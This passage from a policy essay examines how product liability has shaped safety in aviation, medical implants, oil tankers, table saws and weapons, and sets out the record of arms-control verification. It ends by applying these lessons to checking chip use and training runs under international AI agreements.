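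Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by keeping old planes in the air. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986. They estimate that the increase reduced sales of new small aircraft by 90 percent, and that the ageing fleet then raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers also turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. The recession of the early 1980s hurt sales too, so it is unclear how much of the decline was due to liability. But Cessna, which had stopped making small planes because of lawsuits, resumed soon after the 1994 law.

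### Medical implants and their suppliers

Lawsuits can also stop a useful product by driving away companies that only supply materials for it. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after many of its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Similar suits followed over silicone breast implants, and large suppliers began to withdraw from the whole implant market.

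*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. It excludes jaw and breast implants, whose failures might have discouraged research for other reasons. Patents for the remaining implants fell by 36 percent relative to patents for other devices. US firms cut back more than foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. Suppliers of these materials kept innovating, since implants were a small part of their business.

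In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability for medical implants they took no part in designing or making. Implant patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the loss of devices that were never developed cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't subtract the value of injuries that might have been avoided because there were fewer faulty devices.

This is good evidence that liability can be a harmful handicap, but earlier studies found that it usually encouraged innovation. In one, large firms that spent more on liability insurance also spent more on research. In another, medical-device patenting fell in states that had reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, possibly because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment. Galasso and Luo think the danger is greatest where harm is hard to predict and small firms sell products that depend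 on a rich supplier. They give AI and robotics as possible examples.

The response to a lawsuit can also be narrower than in the implant case. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that device makers introduced fewer new products in categories where there had been lawsuits. The decline affected competitors as well as the firms that were sued, but it didn't spread to other categories, and patenting didn't fall.

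### Oil tankers after the *Exxon Valdez*

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of oil. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made shipowners liable for up to $10 million or $1,200 per gross ton, whichever was more, and removed the limit for gross negligence. The owner of a tanker of 100,000 gross tons could owe up to $120 million even without gross negligence. Owners also had to prove that they could pay. The law phased out single-hull tankers between 1995 and 2015.

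Large oil spills in US waters became less frequent before many ships had switched to double hulls. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) found that no tanker or barge spilled more than a million gallons there from 1991 to 1995, compared with 18 such spills from 1973 through 1990. The double-hull rule can't explain the improvement, because it didn't force any ships to retire until 1995. The council attributed the improvement partly to liability and proof-of-funds requirements, and partly to stricter inspections by ports and by the companies that hire tankers.

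Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, tried to separate the effects of different parts of the law, controlling for the amount of oil shipped, the number and size of tankers, and the oil price. The measures other than double hulls were associated with about 63 percent fewer spills of over 10,000 gallons. Double hulls seemed to reduce these large spills further in annual data, but the effect disappeared in quarterly data. For 2004, their model predicted 26 large spills without the law, compared with the five that occurred.

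The 63 percent figure doesn't isolate the effect of liability, because the method attributes to the law any change that began around 1991 and that the other variables don't capture, including greater caution after the *Exxon Valdez*. The prediction of 26 spills is even less reliable, because it extrapolates from only 15 years of earlier data.

The rule on proof of funds shows that an industry can badly misjudge a constraint. Shipowners had to have guarantees by December 28, 1994. Many of their usual insurers, including West P&I, which issued the notice *OPA 90* (1994) to shipowners, refused to provide them because a guarantor would have to let victims sue it directly. A letter quoted in The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, warned of "a serious disruption of our nation's imported oil supply". The US Coast Guard expected no severe disruption, but the industry hotly contested this conclusion,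 according to MarineLink's *Tanker Escorts, COFRs Fill OPA 90 Agenda*.

New insurers filled the gap. The Royal Gazette later reported that one of them, Shoreline, had issued 619 guarantees covering about 20.3 million gross tons. The requirement to show proof of funds also mattered because some large oil companies had left the tanker business, largely to avoid liability. Without it, owners with too little money to pay for a spill could have taken over the work.

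Double hulls were a more expensive constraint. The National Research Council expected them to make new tankers cost 9 to 17 percent more to build and 5 to 13 percent more to run. Together, these increases came to about 10 cents per barrel carried, or at most 1 percent of the delivered price. The US rule covered foreign ships in US waters as well as American ones, and a similar international rule took effect in 1993, so an owner who paid for a second hull had little reason to fear that a rival would do without one.

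Companies can also meet the wording of a mandatory standard without achieving its purpose. The council found that some double-hulled tankers had cargo tanks running the full width of the ship. These ships met the rules, but in an accident they would spill about twice as much oil on average as double-hulled ships with divided tanks. More than half of the smaller double-hulled tankers then in service had undivided tanks.

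### Table-saw brakes

Table saw makers had reason to fear being sued for lacking a safeguard, and some may have responded by keeping it off the market. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a brake that detects skin touching the blade and stops the blade within about five milliseconds, so the user usually gets a small cut instead of losing a finger. Gass offered to license it to the big manufacturers, but none put it on sale.

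The manufacturers had ordinary commercial objections. The brake would have made cheap saws much more expensive, and Gass also wanted royalties. Wet wood could set off the brake by mistake, and each activation ruined the brake cartridge and usually the blade.

The manufacturers worried about lawsuits because US courts often ask whether a product's maker could reasonably have used a safer design. Once one company sold saws with a brake, anyone injured by another company's saw could cite the brake as proof that a safer design was feasible. Each manufacturer was therefore safer from lawsuits if none of them adopted the brake.

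Gass's company, SawStop, later accused the manufacturers of agreeing in 2001 to refuse the technology for this reason. In 2015 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed part of the case to continue because it found the accusation plausible, but it didn't decide whether the accusation was true.

SawStop had started selling its own saws in 2004, so other manufacturers could no longer protect themselves by refusing to adopt the brake. In 2010 a jury awarded $1.5 million to Carlos Osorio, who had badly injured his hand on a Ryobi saw without the brake. An appeals court upheld the award the following year. But the threat of such awards did not make brakes standard on cheap saws.

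A mandatory standard would have removed the advantage of leaving the brake out, and Gass asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission for one in 2003. The commission proposed a rule in 2017 and a revised version in 2023, but had not adopted one two decades after the petition. A standard can favour a company that owns the only practical way to meet it, and opponents argued that this rule would give SawStop a monopoly because it held the main patents. Their fear was realistic, because SawStop had used its patents to block US imports of a competing saw from Bosch. In 2024 SawStop offered to give up an important patent if the rule took effect.

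### Why liability rarely reaches weapons

The US military can ask for a dangerous design and protect the manufacturer from liability for it. In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned after a crash off Virginia. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. A jury awarded $725,000 against the manufacturer.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

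- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment met them;
- the contractor warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government didn't.

The majority reasoned that choosing a weapon's design means weighing safety against combat effectiveness, which is the government's job. If juries could hold contractors liable for following the government's choice, contractors would raise their prices and taxpayers would end up paying the damages. The argument makes sense for dangers that officials understood and accepted. The third condition gives contractors a reason to report dangers they know about, but much less reason to look for new ones.

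The government is also hard to sue. US service members can't claim damages from it for injuries that arise from their service. The law that allows other negligence claims makes exceptions for wartime combat and for harm abroad. The families of the children killed in Minab therefore have almost no way to obtain damages in a US court. Governments are also generally immune in other countries' courts.

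This immunity has limits. In November 2024 a US jury ordered the contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three Iraqis over abuse at the Abu Ghraib prison. But that case concerned the conduct of interrogators, not weapon design, and the verdict came about 20 years after the abuse. A safeguard that mainly protects foreign civilians usually reduces a weapons manufacturer's expected damages by almost nothing.

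### European liability for software and AI

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from December 9, 2026, will make it easier to sue over defective software. A manufacturer will have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The text, reproduced by Lexaris, counts software as a product whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers.

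Victims often can't prove what went wrong inside a complex system, so the directive will also let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, if a company refuses, presume that its product was defective. Companies can't use a contract to escape liability. The law firm Reed Smith adds that failing to provide security updates can itself make a product defective.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. A company that builds free software into a product it sells is responsible for the product. The exemption will probably cover a hobbyist who removes an AI model's safety training and gives the model away, but not a business that sells access to the same model.

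The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and lost data, but it doesn't let a company claim for its own lost profits. It needs national laws to take effect. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that only about a third of member states had published draft laws. Victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

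A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people sue companies that used AI carelessly, including for harms such as discrimination that product liability doesn't cover. If a company had broken a safety duty, courts could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

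The new directive sets a common rule about who pays, and covers foreign products through their importers if necessary, but it doesn't require any particular safeguard. The EU's AI Act comes closer to setting a common minimum standard for safety. Since August 2025 it has required developers who offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks, wherever they are based. The Act exempts AI used only for military purposes, so it doesn't help keep constraints on weapons in place.

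### Insurance for AI

If AI companies face more claims, insurers will have to price the risk. They have few past losses to work from, and one flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of customers at once. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG and two other insurers had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion yet.

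In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering insurance, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, against losses when an AI tool performs badly. Another start-up, AIUC, combines insurance with a safety standard and audits. This could give companies a financial reason to keep their safeguards, as long as the audits detect real differences in risk.

Tanker insurance is a hopeful precedent, since new insurers appeared once the law required guarantees. But tanker owners' liability was usually capped, and insurers had decades of spill records. The cost of an AI catastrophe could exceed what any insurer can pay, and no US state yet requires the largest AI developers to prove they could pay for one.

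### State laws on frontier AI

US states have so far concentrated on making the largest AI developers disclose what they do:

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements | Common floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | For disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | For disclosure |
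| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | For disclosure and outside checking |

None of them sets a minimum level of protection comparable to a double hull. California can penalise a company that breaks its own framework, which makes a voluntary promise harder to ignore. But the company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. A strict promise also creates more legal risk than a vague one, so the law may encourage companies to promise less.

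New York's fines are small for the companies they cover. The state can charge up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. If a one-week delay would cost a company $10 million, the fine alone wouldn't be enough to make it wait, though the risk of bad publicity or a lost contract might be.

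The Illinois audits could matter more, because they don't rely on the company's own account. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes them as the first that any state has required (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). An auditor might find that a company has quietly stopped running a test its framework promises. But if the framework promises very little, a company can pass the audit with weak safeguards.

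Critics often argue that such laws favour large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more sales. A $2 million compliance bill is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.004 percent for one that earns $50 billion. The revenue threshold protects start-ups from most of this burden, but it also leaves out a small company with a dangerous model. WorkBoat's *Shipper support was key to OPA 90's success* says that family-run firms similarly worried that the tanker law's double-hull requirement would force them out of business, but that the industry later embraced the law.

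The other common objection is that regulation helps foreign rivals. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork of rules would hold back American companies. Different deadlines and reporting requirements in each state do add work without necessarily adding safety. But publishing a framework and reporting accidents take much less time than training a model, so these laws are unlikely to decide a race with China.

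A strict limit on what companies may release would put American developers at a more serious disadvantage if it bound only them. The United States could turn away single-hulled tankers under any flag, but it can't easily stop people from downloading a model that a foreign company has published for free.

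## The record of arms agreements with and without inspection

No one can fine a government for leaving out a safeguard the way a government can fine a company, so countries that want a common minimum standard for weapons have to agree on one. Each then wants to know whether the others are complying. Verification is any means of checking this, from spy satellites to inspectors stationed at a factory gate. Many treaties don't provide for it. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, examined 128 arms treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 percent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight.

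### How inspection can endanger the country inspected

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a country may refuse inspectors even if it has no banned weapons to hide, because a visit that shows a base holds none may also show how to attack the base. They call this the trade-off between transparency and security, and consider it the main obstacle to arms control.

In their model, one country might arm in secret while another watches it. Leaving out the discount for future gains, the first country will keep a deal if

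[λ + τ(1 − λ)] S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other side detects an unfinished programme in that period, S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, G is how much the new weapon would improve the cheater's position, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is the reward that a cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. A successful programme counts as discovered, because its owner will want rivals to know about the weapon.

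Suppose a deal saves the two countries 10 units, the weapon is worth 40 to the cheater, and the programme costs 1 per period. If the programme has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the deal holds as long as monitoring would detect the programme at least 22 percent of the time. If the chance is 20 percent, monitoring has to detect it about 63 percent of the time.

Monitoring also has an upper limit, beyond which the watching country learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating is below that limit. If inspections revealed only cheating, there would be no upper limit. A deal would then be possible however tempting it was to cheat, because each side would learn of a violation at once and could respond as it would have without a deal.

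Spies and satellites can sometimes detect enough to make inspections unnecessary. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships without inspections because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. They never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. A factory could switch from airliners to bombers, and only inspectors could have told the difference. Inspectors had done this in Germany after the First World War, but Britain would not admit them at home because they would have discovered how few weapons it had, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

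Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The sites it guarded most closely were Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. That office had also hidden the weapons programmes, which gave inspectors good reason to visit it. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact plotters, so he had good reason to keep inspectors out. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Their suspicion had some basis, since Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

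Negotiators can also shrink a treaty until it covers only what each side can check from outside. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. That summer they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without inspectors. Underground testing remained legal and continued for decades. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) starts from this dispute to draw lessons for AI.

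These cases fit the theory, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and other explanations are possible for each. Domestic politics can also block a treaty, although Coe and Vaynman argue that it does so mainly where the trade-off is severe. The arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. The trade-off hindered agreement at some point in each race, but it did not necessarily cause all of that arming.

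### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best example of negotiators easing the trade-off. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could count missiles in silos, but many of the banned missiles were on launchers that could move at night, so both sides needed inspectors.

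The United States first proposed inspections anytime, anywhere. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American factories, including those working on stealth technology. The later proposal allowed constant monitoring at a single missile plant, where a sensor at the exit would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

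By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. The treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States later withdrew, and the treaty ended in August 2019. American intelligence had found the missile without the help of inspectors, who had been gone for years and had no chance to detect it.

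Detection did not bring Russia back into compliance with the INF Treaty, though the United States stayed in the treaty for five years after making the accusation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington typically plays down violations to protect the negotiating process, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The treaty's last years support this argument, because a constraint that only one side keeps is a handicap. But they are a better argument for deciding in advance how to respond to a violation than against inspection. The Coe and Vaynman model assumes that a cheater loses its reward as soon as the other side finds out.

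*Why Arms Control?* (Wolfsthal, 2020) presents the opposite view of the record as a whole, that verified treaties arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. Nobody can observe the arms race that would have happened without those treaties, but inspectors did watch the United States and the Soviet Union destroy the missiles banned by the INF Treaty.

China was another reason for the American withdrawal. It had never signed the treaty and had built a large force of the missiles that the United States had given up, which left the United States at a disadvantage that even perfect Russian compliance would not have removed. In 2017 the US commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 percent of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty had China been a member.

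### Germ weapons and poison gas

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapon but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, joined it and then expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

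The United States gave up its germ weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little use for them alongside nuclear weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. He may have been justifying his own work, but if his account is accurate, the Soviet Union was racing against a programme that no longer existed, and Soviet visits to American laboratories might have corrected the mistake.

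Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would be unlikely to catch a cheater and might expose secrets about biological defences and commercial products. The objection was self-interested but plausible. A fermenter that grows germs for a weapon can also make vaccines, and a weapons programme can fit into a few rooms, so inspectors would have to look closely at many legitimate sites.

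The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors are best at verifying destruction at known sites, where the owner has already said what is there.

Finding undeclared weapons is much harder than checking declared ones. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had brought it close to war with the United States. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the United Nations held the Syrian government responsible.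 Syrian forces also dropped chlorine, which a country can't simply get rid of because it has ordinary industrial uses.

Inspectors noticed gaps in Syria's declaration early on, so this was only partly a failure of detection. Later in 2017, Syria's ally Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. The following year the OPCW's other members gave it the power to name those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for using nerve gas. Russia had finished destroying its own declared stockpile in 2017. Six months later, according to Britain, Russian agents used a nerve agent called Novichok against a former spy in Salisbury.

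To deal with hidden sites, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious place in another country, though the host may cover up sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. No member asked for such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. A country that demands one and finds nothing will be embarrassed, and may face a similar demand in return.

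### A ban on a weapon few armies wanted

In 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that now discusses autonomous weapons, banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) lists this ban among those that countries regularly respect without any system for checking compliance.

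Armies gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. They may still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs, dazzle people temporarily or damage an enemy's sensors. They already had many other ways to stop a soldier, and a commander who blinded enemy troops could expect the enemy to do the same. There was still some interest in these weapons. A Chinese company was marketing a blinding laser in 1995, and the United States had been developing laser weapons that could damage eyes. It probably helped that countries agreed on the ban before any army depended on the weapon.

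The ban on blinding lasers is weak evidence that uninspected treaties work for weapons that armies do want. Without inspectors, it is also harder to know how well countries have complied, though it would have been hard to hide a laser that had blinded many soldiers in battle.

### The landmine withdrawals

The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. It allows mines meant for vehicles and charges that a soldier sets off by remote control, so in effect it requires a human decision before the weapon kills someone. Members must destroy their stocks within four years. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million mines. Checking depends mainly on members' own reports and on *Landmine Monitor*, an annual survey by campaigners.

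The ban also seemed to affect some countries that never joined. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes how the United States stopped producing anti-personnel mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred them only to Ukraine, in 2024. Russia, which also never joined, has used mines on a very large scale in Ukraine.

In 2025 five members on NATO's eastern edge gave notice that they were leaving. Human Rights Watch (2025) lists the dates on which they filed, and each withdrawal took effect six months later:

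| Country | Gave notice | Left the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Finland | July 10, 2025 | January 10, 2026 |
| Poland | August 20, 2025 | February 20, 2026 |

All five states cited the change in their security since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to UN News (2025). In a statement carried by Counter-IED Report, a trade publication, Finland said it still supported the treaty's humanitarian aims but had assessed its defence needs "in the deteriorated security environment".

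Finland has about 5.6 million people and a border with Russia more than 1,300 kilometres long. Minefields slow an attacker where a small army has no troops to spare, and Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. Many of those mines were anti-vehicle mines, which the Ottawa Treaty allows, but anti-personnel mines laid among them make it more dangerous for soldiers to clear a path on foot. Ukraine says Russia's use of mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

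The five states already faced that disadvantage when they joined the treaty, because Russia was outside it. But by 2025 they thought they were more likely to have to fight. Finland joined only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines. It now plans to buy a million new ones for €100 million, with contracts expected by late 2027 and production from 2028, as Zaghloul (2026) reports in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*.

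Critics of the withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty point first to the victims. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, and links the total to new use, production and acquisition. About 84 percent of the casualties were civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). However, Myanmar and Syria accounted for half of the total, and Finland has not yet made any new mines. The figures are good evidence of the harm mines do to civilians, but they don't measure the effect of the withdrawals.

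The critics' argument about the future is stronger. Mark Hiznay, an editor of Landmine Monitor (2025), warned that if the five countries use mines, clearing the land and helping the victims can take decades. A country lays defensive mines mostly on its own land, where its farmers and children will later walk. That gives its government good reason to map the minefields, but armies lose maps in a retreat, and shelling and floods move mines. In *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, Overton (2026) also fears that the plan will weaken protections for civilians elsewhere.

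A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) calls the harm avoidable, "but only if all countries commit to preventing any further use". Finland could agree and still leave the treaty, because Russia has made no such commitment. The disagreement is over whether a partial ban is worth keeping. A country far from any likely invader gives up almost nothing by keeping it, but Finland or Estonia might lose territory.

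Ukraine is in a different position because it's already at war. Under the treaty, a member that is fighting when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. Instead of withdrawing, Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty doesn't allow, and *Landmine Monitor* has found that it uses mines. The wartime clause was meant to keep the ban in force when armies would most want to break it, but it also gives a country that expects a war a reason to leave before it starts, as the five did.

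The treaty still binds 162 countries, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined recently, but the five countries that left show no sign of returning. Poland and Finland plan to make millions of mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026), and Lithuania plans production too. The five were worried about a country that had never joined and was laying its mines openly. They did not suspect other members of cheating, so better inspection would not have prevented this.

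Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on March 6, 2025, the first country to do so. Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. Lithuania's government gave similar reasons, arguing that the weapons are effective against massed troops and vehicles and that Russia uses them freely. The United States, also outside the convention, had supplied them to Ukraine since 2023. Critics replied that Lithuania, which had never owned any, would endanger its own civilians and encourage other countries to leave. The first notices of withdrawal from the landmine treaty followed less than four months later, although fear of Russia could explain both decisions.

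### Proving that a person fired

An inspector can count mines and missiles, but whether a human controls a drone depends on its software. Gubrud and Altmann, two physicists who belong to a campaign group for robot arms control, think it is virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no hidden autonomous mode, and that no military would accept such an intrusive inspection. An inspection would also be pointless if the owner could install an update the next day.

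One proposal is to check the attack afterwards instead of the weapon beforehand. The console would record what the operator saw, their hands on the controls and the commands given. The operator and the responsible commander would each have a physical key that identified them, and the weapon wouldn't work without the keys.

The country would keep this record secret. A sealed device on the console, called a "glass box" because everyone could study its design, would store only the time and a "hash" of the record, which is a short code computed from the file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the code, but nobody can work out the file from the code. Inspectors would visit periodically to collect the hashes, which would be meaningless to a spy.

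A second glass box on the weapon would record when it fired and receive the code sent from the console. A code issued before the shot would show that the weapon had been in contact with a particular console when someone gave the order. If an attack looked suspicious, the treaty organisation could ask for the record and check it against the stored hash, and the country would have to reveal only that one engagement.

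Much like the sensor at the gate of the Soviet missile plant, the hash lets an inspector answer one question without learning much else. The record could also show how long the operator looked at the target, which is the evidence missing from the dispute over whether Israeli officers spent only 20 seconds on each name.

Gubrud and Altmann call their scheme a conceptual sketch, and no country has adopted it. Altmann still argues for such secure records in *Verification Is Possible* (2024). But the scheme dates from a time when drones were large and expensive and returned to base. Ukraine and Russia now use huge numbers of small drones that explode on impact, destroying any box on board. The box on the console would survive, but an army would have to register and maintain an enormous number of them during a war. A country could also keep some drones off the register. Gubrud and Altmann answer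 this concern in part by arguing that an effective autonomous weapon needs large-scale testing, which is hard to hide. That argument was more convincing before cheap drones and commercial software made testing easier.

### Checking large AI systems

OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared limits for every leading AI developer, and others want governments to agree on such limits. An agreement would have one advantage, because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity and are about as hard to hide as a battleship under construction. It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing, and the finished model is a file that someone could carry out on a portable drive.

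Some of the checks already exist. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates in-person chip counts as established but invasive, and remote video inspection as relatively established. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much power, because they need the information for billing. Large training runs also stand out because they draw high power steadily for a long time.

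These records can help software distinguish AI training from other work. The software has proved accurate in clouds where customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their training. Its accuracy also falls when someone splits the training between several providers. An arms agreement has to work against a government trying to cheat, so accuracy with cooperative customers is not enough.

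Chip tracking is at an earlier stage. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes what it calls a novel method. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A cheater can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. The method doesn't require an inspector to enter the building, but it depends on the chip having a secret key that nobody can copy to another machine, and it reveals only where the chip is.

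*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys tracking, inspections and export controls for agreements that would limit computing power. It covers only technical feasibility and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, such as the secrets inspectors might learn. A technically feasible method could therefore still fail in a negotiation.

The more ambitious proposals would check the AI work itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six overlapping layers of verification, so that a cheater would have to defeat several at once. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced a determined attack.

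One proposal is for inspectors to repeat part of a training run. The developer commits in advance to a record of each step, perhaps by handing over hashes. Inspectors then choose steps at random and rerun them on hardware they trust. If a developer had falsified 1 percent of 10,000 steps, rerunning 300 would expose at least one false step about 95 percent of the time. That is only 3 percent of the steps, but inspectors would need access to some of the developer's data and code, or a secure place to rerun the steps where neither side could spy on the other.

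Rivals also have to trust the equipment that makes the records. A country might suspect an American monitoring chip of spying on it, and the United States would have similar doubts about a Chinese one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all data entering or leaving a group of AI chips, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The method would provide raw evidence of what the chips did, which other tools would still have to interpret, and it doesn't address undeclared chips.

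Undeclared chips are a weakness of all the methods that monitor work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that governments would know about large data centres but might miss small secret ones. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and researchers could develop new AI methods at a hidden site. According to the paper, monitoring the largest data centres would still be useful because a cheater couldn't use the new methods there. It would be less useful if better AI methods let a small site do what now takes a large one.

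A data centre also holds the secrets its owner most wants to protect, including trained models, research methods and customers' data. On Coe and Vaynman's theory, countries should therefore find it easier to limit the number of chips than to limit what the chips do. But a limit on chips would also restrict harmless work.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that the United States could use export controls to test verification tools that a later agreement would need. But these controls check only one side, and China may distrust a tool that the United States first used to deny it chips. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws instead on past cooperation between the two countries. It argues that verification could let each make safety commitments with more confidence that the other was keeping its own.

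*Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 overview by David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, concludes that the tools for checking AI workloads aren't ready to deploy. Until they are, governments that agreed to pause AI training would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on older methods, such as satellites and inspectors, to confirm that they stayed off. Workload checks would later allow the data centres to restart for permitted uses, which would make a pause much less expensive for those countries.
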